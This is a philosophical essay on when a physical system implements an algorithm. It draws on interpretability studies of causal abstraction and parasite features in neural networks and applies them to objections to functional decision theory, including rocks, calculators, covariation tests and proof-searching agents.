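A translation might exist without anyone being able to find it. Sutter and colleagues searched for translations with a method called *distributed alignment search*, which leaves the network's weights fixed and adjusts the translation until interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. They measured success by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new test interventions after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. They compared three kinds of map:

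- The *identity map* leaves the units as they are, and the search only chooses which units to assign to each step.
- A *linear map* rotates a layer's space of values, as in the 2024 work.
- A *non-linear map* is itself a reversible neural network, which can rearrange a layer's values in much more complicated ways.

They first trained a small network, with three layers of 16 units, to more than 99% accuracy on the two-pairs task. They then tested it against three algorithms. One makes both comparisons as separate steps, another makes only the first comparison as a separate step, and the last stores a copy of the first object.

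With non-linear maps, the two algorithms that make comparisons fitted every layer almost perfectly. With linear maps, they fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, so a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network keeps the comparisons in its earlier layers.

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with all three maps, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for the complicated translation the proof describes. When trained on 1,280,000 interventions, the map never got above 55% even on the training data, but when trained on only 1,000, it got above 99% on them.

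They then tested four language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned this task.

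| Network | Solves the task | Accuracy with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained | Yes | Near-perfect for two of the three algorithms |
| Small network, untrained | No | Over 80% for the algorithm with both comparisons |
| Pythia, all four sizes, untrained | No | Near-perfect |
| Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than before training |
| Pythia 410M, trained | Yes | Near-perfect |

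An untrained network has random weights and can't do the task, so these results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can. They don't contradict it, because the measure counts only runs with an intervention. Without an intervention, an untrained Pythia model still gives wrong answers, so strictly speaking the algorithm isn't an abstraction of it. The high score is still a serious problem for the method, because the non-linear map is solving the task. The model's layers contain information about the sentence, as any lossless scrambling of it would, and the map learns to turn that information into the right answer.

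Sutter and colleagues also tested two networks whose algorithms they knew in advance. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are comparisons between objects. This is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", so there are two natural algorithms with different intermediate steps. They trained the first network to use one algorithm and the second to use the other, with each network keeping its intermediate steps in a chosen layer. In that layer, with linear maps, the algorithm the network was trained to use scored perfectly, while the other scored only about 75% or 65%, depending on the network. Non-linear maps almost eliminated the difference in the first network and eliminated it in the second.

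There is growing evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, so researchers who use only linear maps could miss an algorithm that a network really uses. If they allow any map, they will find algorithms that the network doesn't use. They could accept a more complicated map only when it improves the fit enough, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much improvement justifies a given increase in complexity.

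### Implementation and generalization

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their liberal notion of implementation. They hold that a causal explanation should show how to change what a system does. Even a contrived translation does this, since it specifies an operation on the network for every intervention on the algorithm and lets us change one variable without changing the others. They think we could ask for little more if we wanted to explain only a fixed set of responses by one network at one time.

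However, we usually also want an explanation to tell us what to expect in new cases. Suppose a child succeeds at the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she uses the circuit with two comparisons. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed with arrows. If she fails, we'll doubt that she was using a general procedure for comparing pairs. A translation that only matches familiar inputs with the right outputs gives us no reason to expect success with arrows. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a contrived mapping can make a claim of implementation true without making it explanatory. They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

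An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their main tests on Pythia used new sentences but reused names from training. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

This test distinguishes a network that can do the task from one that can't, but it doesn't show that generalization can distinguish two algorithms within a capable network. In the experiment with P, Q and R, non-linear maps for both algorithms succeeded on new examples, though these were of the same kind as the training examples. Geiger and colleagues also remark that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the contrived translations. That is true of the algorithm that stayed near 50%, but a reversible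 network did learn the maps for untrained networks well, and those maps were also contrived.

Geiger and colleagues' reply is less useful to an agent than to a scientist. They expect the right restrictions on mappings to vary with the system, the task and what we want to explain. But whether a twin's choice would change with the agent's shouldn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. The agent could still use their generalization test. A network that has matched her choices in a thousand familiar problems may not match them in the one she now faces, and how well it generalizes to new problems is evidence about whether it will.

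### Restricted maps

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines a restriction on the maps that gives each concept its own block of learned coordinates and requires interventions on the block to match interventions on the concept. Requiring separate blocks would not by itself exclude the translations in the triviality theorem, because they also give each step its own coordinate. But the paper's definition covers every value that a block could take, whereas the theorem covers only values that some run produces.

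Even linear maps can produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly uses singular verbs with singular subjects and plural verbs with plural ones. They add a unit to one layer that registers the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. We can then choose a direction in the layer's space halfway between the new unit and the direction that controls the verb's number. If we copy the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, we also push the model towards a plural verb. Gender then seems to control the verb's number, although the gender unit has no effect on the model's output.

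They call such a false match a *parasite feature* and prove that an invertible linear map can create one under fairly mild conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must steer the output, and each group must be compact enough that moving within it doesn't change the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They also found a parasite feature where a researcher might have expected a real one. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. One hypothesis is that it has a variable for whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry and adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so copying the variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations hadn't found such a variable. A search using a slightly more flexible linear map did, and interventions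 on the variable mostly had the predicted effect. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions picked out by the map, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

So the model hardly needs those dimensions for addition, although it might represent the carry differently, and networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. An agent who suspects that a predictor's network follows her reasoning step by step could use the same check. If deleting the supposed steps leaves the network's forecasts unchanged, the network probably computes them in some other way.

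## The objection that functional decision theory gives no determinate advice

According to functional decision theory, an agent should consider what would happen if her decision function had a different output. If nothing settles which physical processes compute that function, the theory doesn't determine what would happen, so it doesn't determine what she should do. MacAskill (2019) raises this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, along with several others that don't concern implementation.

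### Two calculators and the US economy

Take an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. The foreign one shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and no sign where the ordinary one shows a minus. For 2 + 3, one displays 5 and the other −5. If the sign means abroad what it means here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and gives its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers abroad, they run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and no deeper fact about whether their algorithms are the same. This gives an argument about interpretation:

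1. In Newcomb's problem, the theory's advice depends on whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm or a representation of it.
2. Whether two processes run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their inputs and outputs.
3. The choice of interpretation is arbitrary.
4. So the agent should take one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another, and nothing decides between them.

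MacAskill thinks the best reply would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. But he expects such an account to cause trouble of another kind:

1. On almost all accounts, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, because many mappings fit it.
2. So a process with no bearing on the agent's choice, such as some part of the US economy, might happen to have the same structure as her algorithm.
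3. When she supposes that her algorithm has a different output, everything that runs it changes in the supposition.
4. So the economy changes too, and this affects which option the theory recommends.

Functional decision theory gives no advice if the argument about interpretation is right, and it gives advice for irrelevant reasons if the argument about the economy is right.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog restates both arguments in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) and adds a puzzle. Suppose the agent's opponent in a prisoner's dilemma has been psychologically identical to her until now, and in fact defects. It seems she should defect too. But if she defects, they are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect.

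The puzzle arises from letting this one choice determine whether the algorithms are the same. If strong conditionals determine it instead, the answer depends on what each player would do across many situations, and it doesn't change while the agent deliberates. If the opponent computes the agent's function from the same input, both of them defect, and functional decision theory counts the agent's defection as a mistake. Otherwise, the agent is right to defect.

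### A change of notation

One reader replied below MacAskill's critique that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one translation turns the workings of one into those of the other. If a simulation of an agent writes its answers in French, the agent can compare the outcome of "one-box" together with "une boîte" to the outcome of "two-box" together with "deux boîtes", without deciding whether the English and French algorithms are the same.

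The reply also works for the minus sign. Suppose the agent's reasoning ends in 1 if she takes one box and −1 if she takes both, while the predictor's machine shows the opposite sign. The predictor knows this and fills the opaque box when the machine shows −1. We can say that the machine runs the agent's algorithm in another notation, or that it computes the negative of her output. On either description, if she takes one box, the machine shows −1 and the opaque box is full, so she takes one box. The second description requires the theory to count things that depend on her output through a further step, but Yudkowsky and Soares already do this when they count the scribe who copies down a calculator's display.

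The calculator example shows that what counts as "the same algorithm" can depend on interpretation, but it doesn't show that the theory's advice does. In Papayannopoulos and colleagues' terms, the minus sign is a difference in labeling. But MacAskill's premise that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary also covers how physical states are grouped, and translating between notations doesn't help with that.

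### A rock with a prize

A variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, shows the damage that free grouping can do. The variant adds a rock, and someone has written down a Putnam-style mapping that matches the rock's conditions over seven minutes to the steps of the agent's decision function. The mapping labels some of the rock's possible final conditions "cooperate" and others "defect". A trust will pay the agent $2,000,000 if the rock ends up in a "defect" condition.

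If the agent doesn't count the rock as an instance, her chance of the prize is the same whatever she chooses, so she can ignore it. If she does count it, she supposes that its label will match her output:

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She leaves the rock out** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperate |
| **She counts the rock** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 + $2,000,000 = $2,001,000 | Defect |

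The reasoning that leads her to defect has three premises:

1. A process computes her function if some mapping matches its states to the function's steps.
2. If two systems compute the same function, the behavior of both depends on that function's output.
3. When she considers an output, she supposes that everything that depends on it changes to match.

The first premise, the simple mapping account, implies that the rock is an instance. Yudkowsky and Soares don't assert this account, but they leave "computing the same function" undefined, so their theory doesn't rule it out. The second premise is their definition of subjunctive dependence. The third is also part of the theory, since Soares and Levinstein write that all instantiations of a function vary together in the scenarios the agent imagines. Without the second and third premises, calling the rock an instance would only redescribe it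 and wouldn't affect the theory's advice.

The agent also cannot exclude the rock on the grounds that it is a separate object somewhere else. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), Soares rejects the idea that "you" refers to a single physical instantiation of an algorithm. Schwarz makes a related point as a criticism in *On Functional Decision Theory*. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but a supposition about a function's output is not limited to any place or time. Schwarz thinks we have no good model of how to reason from such a general supposition, even when what it supposes is possible.

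In reality, sunlight and air determine how the rock ends up, and the agent's choice makes no difference:

| Label of the rock's final condition | Both players cooperate | Both players defect |
|---|---|---|
| **"Cooperate"** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **"Defect"** | $3,000,000 | $2,001,000 |

In either row, she loses $999,000 if both players defect. When she counts the rock, she compares the top left figure with the bottom right one.

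A functional theorist can't reject the rock just by pointing to this table, because the causal theorist's case for defecting against the twin has the same form. The functional theorist needs a relevant difference between the twin and the rock. The obvious candidate is that the twin's choice would change if the agent's did, while the rock's condition wouldn't, but this makes covariation rather than computation the test of what counts.

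Kocurek proposes a different reading of the theory, which happens to weaken the third premise. He takes "the agent's algorithm" to mean whichever algorithm she would be using in the imagined case, not the one she actually uses. Supposing that she defects then means supposing that she has a different algorithm, which is possible. A rock that matched her old algorithm needn't match the new one, so the rock can stay as it is.

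But the same is true of the twin, unless something else connects the twin to her. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant and find that the agent would have to imagine all her predictors responding to the new function as well. Kocurek supposes that a predictor has some reliable indicator of how the agent's algorithm behaves. That would distinguish a predictor from a rock, but it replaces the question of what implements her algorithm with that of what reliably indicates how the algorithm behaves.

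### How liberal an account of implementation has to be

The objection's strength depends on how many computations each physical system performs. If every system performs every computation, the agent can't even consistently describe what would happen if her function gave a different output. Suppose the function in fact outputs "cooperate" and the rock ends up in condition r. Every mapping that makes the rock an instance of the function must then label r "cooperate". To imagine the output "defect", she has to imagine the rock in some other condition labeled "defect". But the simple mapping account doesn't restrict the labels of conditions that never occur, so for any such condition, one mapping labels it "defect" and another, equally acceptable, labels it "cooperate". No condition of the rock therefore counts as "defect" under all the mappings. The same problem affects every other object, including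 her twin.

If the most extreme version of pancomputationalism is true, MacAskill is right that functional decision theory gives no advice. But his argument about interpretation then depends on that version, which Putnam's theorem about rocks doesn't establish for decision functions, because they take inputs.

The economy example needs only the weaker claim that each system performs many computations, but the agent's own algorithm has to be among those the economy performs. On an account as strict as Chalmers's, part of the economy would have to satisfy the strong conditionals for every input her function can take. The function takes her whole world-model as an input, so a match would be an extraordinary coincidence.

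If such a match did occur, the economy would contain something like an accidental duplicate of her reasoning, and MacAskill could no longer assume that its behavior was "clearly irrelevant" to her choice. But a match that may be relevant in this way will hardly ever occur, since matches are likely only on a lax account of computation, which makes them irrelevant. Very simple agents are more likely to have accidental duplicates, because a program that defects whatever its input computes the same function as any device whose output never changes, and there are many such devices.

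Finally, suppose an account excludes rocks and economies but allows a few groupings of one device's states, as with Shagrir's circuits. The agent can work out the advice under each grouping, and it will often be the same. When it isn't, she may think one grouping is correct but not know which. If she gives probability q to the view that the prize device is an instance, she values defecting at $1,000 + $2,000,000 × q, so she defects if q is above 0.4995. With a prize of $2 billion, the threshold falls to about 0.0005. If there is no fact of the matter, q isn't the probability of anything, and the theory advises her only relative to a grouping. This is a real gap, but it affects only a few unusual cases.

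The inputs to a decision function raise a similar difficulty, even when nobody disputes which algorithm is running. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it advises him to have them.

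This advice depends on counting the father as an instance. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent supposes that the function gives a different output when applied to her own beliefs and observations. The father's beliefs presumably differed from hers in many ways, so he counts only if those differences don't matter. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may hold fixed the outputs for other problems. If she may not, the theory will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

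Elsewhere in his critique, MacAskill objects to drawing any sharp boundary. He imagines a series of Newcomb problems that begins with a mindless physical process determining what is in the box. In each case the process is slightly more like a predictor, until it is one. At some point, a tiny physical change switches the theory's advice from two boxes to one. Demski, a defender of functional decision theory who commented on a draft of the critique, answers that every theory's advice can switch suddenly. For example, a slight change can make an option worth 0.999 better than one worth 1.

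Demski's comparison isn't quite fair, because in his example the options are almost equally good when the advice switches. In MacAskill's series, two-boxing goes from being $1,000 better to being $979,000 worse, if the final predictor is right 99% of the time. A functional decision theorist could avoid the jump by letting dependence come in degrees, but would then need an account of partial implementation.

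### Demski's reply that other theories need the same fact

Demski accepts that functional decision theory needs a fact about which algorithms physical processes run. He says he needs such a fact anyway for anthropic reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from their own existence or try to work out which of several similar observers they are. He says he also needs it for the computational view of mind. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are going on in it, and on its physical details only insofar as they determine those computations. Someone who denies that there are facts about computation has to give up this view.

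This challenges critics who hold a computational view of mind, but not those who reject it. Searle, for example, argued against that view on the grounds that there are no such facts. Even if Demski is right that several theories need the fact, those theories might all be mistaken. They also may not need the same fact. A theory of mind has to specify which processes have experiences, while functional decision theory has to specify which processes are tied to a choice. If a predictor works through the agent's reasoning on paper, the calculation might be tied to her choice even if it has no experiences.

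Another commenter on the critique goes further, suggesting that nobody could reason abstractly without being able to identify algorithms in physical processes, but admits not knowing how to justify this. People recognize addition in calculators of unfamiliar design, so they must be using some constraints on interpretation. We can't infer from this what those constraints are, or whether they determine which algorithms, if any, a rock implements.

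Demski agrees with MacAskill about what the constraints must achieve. He says that a successful account shouldn't attribute very many algorithms to every process, and he calls the tendency to do so one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. He may be conceding more than he needs to, since an account can attribute many algorithms to a rock as long as the agent's isn't one of them.

He also mentions simplified models in which a theory of this kind is well defined. One is the single-player extensive-form game, a tree of choices and chance events that shows what the agent knows at each point. In such a game, the agent can choose the policy with the highest expected value. No question about implementation comes up, because whoever draws the tree has already marked every point at which the agent's policy operates.

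### Whether causal decision theory has a matching problem

Demski adds that causal decision theory also takes something for granted, namely a description of what causes what. The parallel is clear in Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas:

- Causal theory picks the a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).
- Functional theory picks the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for her observations, V for the value of the outcome and E for its expected value. G is a graph with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. The operation "do" intervenes on one variable and changes only the variables downstream of it in the graph. A causal agent sets the variable for her physical act, and a functional agent sets the variable for her function's output. Both take the graph as given. For the functional agent, the dispute about the rock is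 about whether G should have an arrow from her function to the rock.

An agent who follows causal decision theory can also go wrong by choosing bad variables. Suppose she describes the twin prisoner's dilemma using her own act and a variable called MATCH, which is 1 if both players do the same thing. She is sure that MATCH is 1. If her graph has no arrow from her act to MATCH, then setting her act to "cooperate" leaves MATCH at 1, which implies that her twin cooperates too. Under causal decision theory, she should then cooperate.

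A causal theorist will say that the graph is missing an arrow from the agent's act to whether the two acts match. The agent can't affect what her twin does in another room, so changing her own act changes whether they match. Once the graph includes this arrow and one from the twin's act to whether they match, the agent defects, just as she would with more natural variables. An odd choice of variables is therefore harmless as long as the graph gets the physical effects right. The agent could check these effects by letting a coin decide her act and seeing whether her twin's act followed the coin.

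A functional agent has no such test, because nobody can give a function an output it doesn't have and see what the rock does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their formula has "shakier philosophical foundations" than the causal one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

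Demski doubts that the causal theorist's advantage is that large. He imagines a robot playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might learn more easily that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. If the robot varied its moves as a test, the copy would vary its own in the same way. Only something that reached just one of them, such as a coin toss, would reveal that they were independent. So ordinary experiments can sometimes detect a shared computation, although they wouldn't detect one in the rock, which doesn't follow the robot's moves under any mapping fixed beforehand.

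Causal theorists also accept some indeterminacy. Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, arranges their theories by how much they take to be determinate. The earliest assume that each option would always have a definite outcome. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms assume only that each outcome would have a definite chance, and Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow even the chances to be indeterminate. But none of this makes causal theories' advice depend on what a rock computes. If an agent's act doesn't affect the rock, she holds the rock's state fixed when comparing her options, whatever labels anyone gives it.

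Demski once argued that causal decision theorists face the same difficulty as functional ones, because physics is mathematics and so supposing a different physical event also means supposing different mathematics. Another commenter replied that we can suppose a physical system is in a different state and apply its usual rule from there. This may break a law of nature at one moment, but it doesn't change any mathematics, and Demski withdrew the argument. He also suggests that hypotheticals about a function's output may be subjective, as many people think probabilities are, though he grants that greater indeterminacy still counts against a theory.

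## Finding instances by what would change with the agent's output

An agent who can't say which physical processes compute her decision function may still be able to say what would change if the function's output were different. This suggests a test that doesn't mention implementation. She sets the function's output to another value, works out what else changes, and counts a process as relevant to her decision only if it also changes. Yudkowsky and Soares already require this in principle. In their theory, an agent comparing two actions imagines changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on her output, though they leave open how she finds those things.

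This covariation test also picks out things that are not instances. A scribe who copies down a calculator's display passes the test without computing anything. This breadth is an advantage for an agent who wants to know what her choice would affect.

### The test in Newcomb's problem

Functional decision theory's formula includes a logical intervention, written do(FDT(P, G, x) = a), that sets the function's output to a chosen value. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's graph G has arrows from the function's output to her act and to the prediction. A separate node for whether the predictor is right this time also has an arrow to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and the act together determine the payoff.

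When the agent sets the function's output to "one box", the change passes along both arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing, and the probability that the box is full becomes 0.99. When she sets it to "two boxes", that probability becomes 0.01. A causal agent intervenes on her act, which has no arrow to the box, so her intervention leaves the probability unchanged.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) expresses the same idea without a graph. The agent has a policy π₀, which gives the probability of each action, and each thing that may depend on her has a policy

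πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀).

If Fⱼ returns whatever policy it receives, then j is effectively a copy of the agent. The model doesn't distinguish an exact copy, which has the agent's observations, from something that merely acts as she does in every relevant situation. If Fⱼ swaps the two actions, j always does the opposite of what the agent does, but it still passes the covariation test. If Fⱼ is constant, j fails the test.

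### A mapping fitted to a rock

Suppose the agent's function outputs "cooperate", a rock ends up in condition r, and a Putnam-style mapping labels r "cooperate". Now suppose we set the output to "defect" instead. If the rock then ends up in some other condition, which the mapping labels "defect", it passes the test. If the rock still ends up in r, the mapping no longer matches the function, and the rock fails.

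The usual way of reasoning about choices favors the second. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, considers what would have been true if someone had chosen differently, on a reading that holds fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. This reading holds fixed the rock's condition, but also the twin's act, so a functional theorist needs a reason to hold the rock's condition fixed that doesn't apply to the twin's act.

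One reason is that whoever wrote the mapping had to know both the conditions the rock went through and the steps the function went through. Had the function's output been "defect", the same procedure would have produced a mapping that labels r "defect". In a graph, arrows would run to the mapping from both the rock's history and the function, but no arrow would run from the function to the rock. Intervening on the function would therefore change the mapping but not the rock.

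Soares and Levinstein describe a blackmail case with the same structure. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these holds:

- the rumor is false, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when she gets the letter; or
- the rumor is true, and she won't pay.

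Once she has the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that she has no termites. But a policy of paying affects only whether the letter comes, not whether she has termites. Paying and having termites are correlated among people who receive the letter, because whether it comes depends on both. Similarly, the rock's condition and the function's output are correlated only after someone has picked a mapping that fits both.

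The twin is different because we can check that she reasons in the same way as the agent, and so computes the agent's function, before we know what either of them decides. The mapping from her brain to the function also works for other situations, so there is good reason to keep it fixed when we suppose a different output. If we do, the twin's act has to change too.

In the case of the rock and the prize, the agent should therefore not count the rock as one of her instances, and should cooperate with her twin. This assumes that the trust chose the winning conditions without first working out her function. If the trust did work out her function, it is a predictor and passes the test, although the rock still fails.

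### Reversed signs and stored codes

Suppose a process displays e(d) whenever the function's output is d, where e is a rule that gives a different result for each output. If the output changes from d to d′, the display changes from e(d) to e(d′), so the process passes the test for any such rule. In MacAskill's example of the foreign calculator, e reverses the sign.

A predictor might also store her forecast in code. Let 1 stand for taking one box and 0 for taking both. She has a secret key, which is also 0 or 1. If the key is 0 she stores the forecast as it is, and if the key is 1 she stores the opposite. Suppose her key is 1 and the agent's function outputs 1, so she stores 0. Somewhere nearby is a rock whose final condition we read as 0, and somebody has noticed that a key of 1 would "decode" it to 1 as well. The two cases look alike until the output is set to something else:

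| | Function outputs 1 | Function outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bit the predictor stores** | 0 | 1 |
| **Predictor's key, chosen beforehand** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bit read from the rock** | 0 | 0 |
| **Rock's key, fitted afterwards** | 1 | 0 |

If the agent's output were different, the predictor's stored bit would change and its key would stay the same, whereas with the rock only the key would change. A bit can therefore depend on the output even when the code for reading it is complicated, as long as the code itself doesn't depend on the output.

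If the rule gives the same result for every output, the result doesn't depend on the output, as with a broken calculator that always shows 0. With more than two possible outputs, a rule may preserve some differences between them and lose others. For example, if a predictor records only whether the agent's answer is positive, the record depends on the answer's sign but not its size.

### Agents that search for proofs

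In the approaches described so far, someone supplies the graph. In 2010, members of the LessWrong forum began to design updateless agents that work out the dependences themselves. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) treats the agent and the world as two deterministic programs, agent() and world(), and lets the agent read the code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", then returns the a with the highest u it has found.

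The world program in this setup takes no inputs, and nothing in it is marked as being under the agent's control. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that this is as it should be, because an agent that relies on marked dependences will overlook unmarked ones. Nesov's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor's code always gives the same output as the agent's but needn't resemble it in any other way. In slightly simplified form, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

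```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    extra  = 1000    if agent() == 2     else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

An agent that searched this program for its own code would find it only in the line for `extra`. It would treat the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes. A proof-searching agent can do better:

1. It proves from the two pieces of code that predictor() = agent().
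2. It supposes that agent() = 1. Then predictor() = 1, the opaque box holds $1,000,000, there is no extra $1,000, and world() = 1,000,000.
3. It supposes that agent() = 2. Then predictor() = 2, the opaque box is empty, and world() = 1,000.
4. It returns 1.

The two programs don't need to return the same value. If predictor() provably equals 3 − agent(), and the world fills the box when predictor() is 2, the agent reaches the same conclusion by the same steps. We could also add a line that computes a rock's final state from the sunlight and the air. The agent could prove that this line gives the same result whichever action it supposes, so the rock wouldn't affect the comparison, whatever labels anyone had given it.

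Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that such an agent doesn't need to locate itself in the world, because a proof about the outcome does so implicitly. Their version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to one. For example, it might play a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, with payoffs of 3 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. It finds no proof that either action leads to 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

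### Where the dependences come from

Critics can object that the covariation test is circular. The test is supposed to reveal which of the predictor and the rock depends on the agent's function, but one must already know this to draw an arrow from the function to the predictor and none to the rock. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula takes the graph as given, and they call inferring it "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. The 2024 model also takes its functions Fⱼ as given.

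Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in an opponent written in a foreign programming language, or disguised in some other way. Even a complete list of copies wouldn't be enough, because the graph should also connect the agent's function to some opponents that aren't copies. For example, an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise should have one arrow from the agent's function and another from some source of randomness. A commenter on Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) remarks that anyone who can find all the agent's instances in order to operate on them has already solved the problem.

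This objection partly applies to the argument about the rock, because the reason for leaving out an arrow was itself a judgment about what the mapping depends on.

Proof search offers the best reply, because it replaces the list of instances with a description of the world from which the agent derives each dependence. Suppose the description consists of equations for the voltages in a predictor's circuits. The agent would have to prove that the circuits end up in one condition if agent() = 1 and in another if agent() = 2. The proof might well use an interpretation mapping, but the agent would have to prove, rather than stipulate, that the mapping fits whichever output it supposes.

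This answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to write a program that describes the physical world and assigns a value to what happens in it, which is the translation problem Dai left open. The toy programs also include agent() by name at least once, while a physical description would contain only particles and fields. A proof about particles and fields would be enormously longer than the four steps above.

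Kocurek suggests a more practical approach, in which artificial agents learn from experience which graphs earn them the most in typical situations. An agent whose graph had arrows connecting it to rocks would tend to lose money, so training should remove those arrows. But this approach works only for dependences that resemble ones the agent has met before, and it doesn't settle a single strange case.

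### Supposing something impossible

If the agent's function outputs "cooperate", supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*, and on the orthodox account of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true. The covariation test would then be useless, because it would be true that if the function's output were "defect", the twin would defect, but also that the twin would cooperate and that the rock would melt.

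Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues against the orthodox account with examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. Nor can any algorithm decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, which is known as the halting problem. Jenny compares two claims:

- If the validity problem were decidable by an algorithm, the halting problem would be too.
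- If the validity problem were decidable by an algorithm, arithmetical truth would be too.

Jenny holds that the first is true and the second false, although both have the same impossible antecedent. They differ because a method for deciding validity could be turned into a method for solving the halting problem, but it wouldn't be enough to decide every question of arithmetic. This suggests a way to constrain suppositions about decision functions. We can ask what follows about a process from its description and the function's output, which is roughly what a proof-searching agent does.

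According to Kocurek's survey, some general theories of counterpossibles add impossible worlds to the possible ones and compare their similarity to ours, while others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek favors treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. On this view, we evaluate a counterpossible by looking for other interpretations of its terms that make the antecedent true and checking whether they also make the consequent true.

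This helps with Schwarz's worry that supposing a contradiction could break the laws of probability by giving both a statement and its negation a probability of 1. Kocurek replies that "not" can have a different meaning in the agent's supposition while keeping its ordinary meaning when a theorist states the laws. But Kocurek also says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and that context determines which. This leaves the main question about the rock open, because we would still need a reason to reject a reinterpretation on which the rock's condition changes along with the function's output.

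Many agents can avoid the problem by taking "my algorithm" to mean whichever algorithm they would be using, as Kocurek proposes. Kocurek thinks the problem arises mainly for agents that are certain of their own algorithm and would remain certain whatever its output. An artificial agent that can read its source code might be in that position, and proof-searching agents are designed to read theirs.

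### Spurious proofs

A proof-searching agent uses the ordinary "if ... then" of logic rather than counterpossibles. Such a conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. The agent takes at most one of the actions it considers, so the conditionals about the others are all true, whatever payoff they specify.

Slepnev's 2010 post explains why this often does no harm. If the agent could derive a contradiction from supposing that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action leads to an arbitrarily high payoff. It would then take the action, which would make the supposition true and arithmetic inconsistent. So the conditional about the action the agent takes must be right. The argument does not show this for the actions the agent rejects.

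Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can go wrong. In the example, an agent can take $5 or $10, and it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The example uses Löb's theorem, which says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it also proves S.

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves that the agent takes the $5.
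2. Then it proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. It therefore also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because the antecedent is refutable.
3. If the agent finds this proof before the genuine one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
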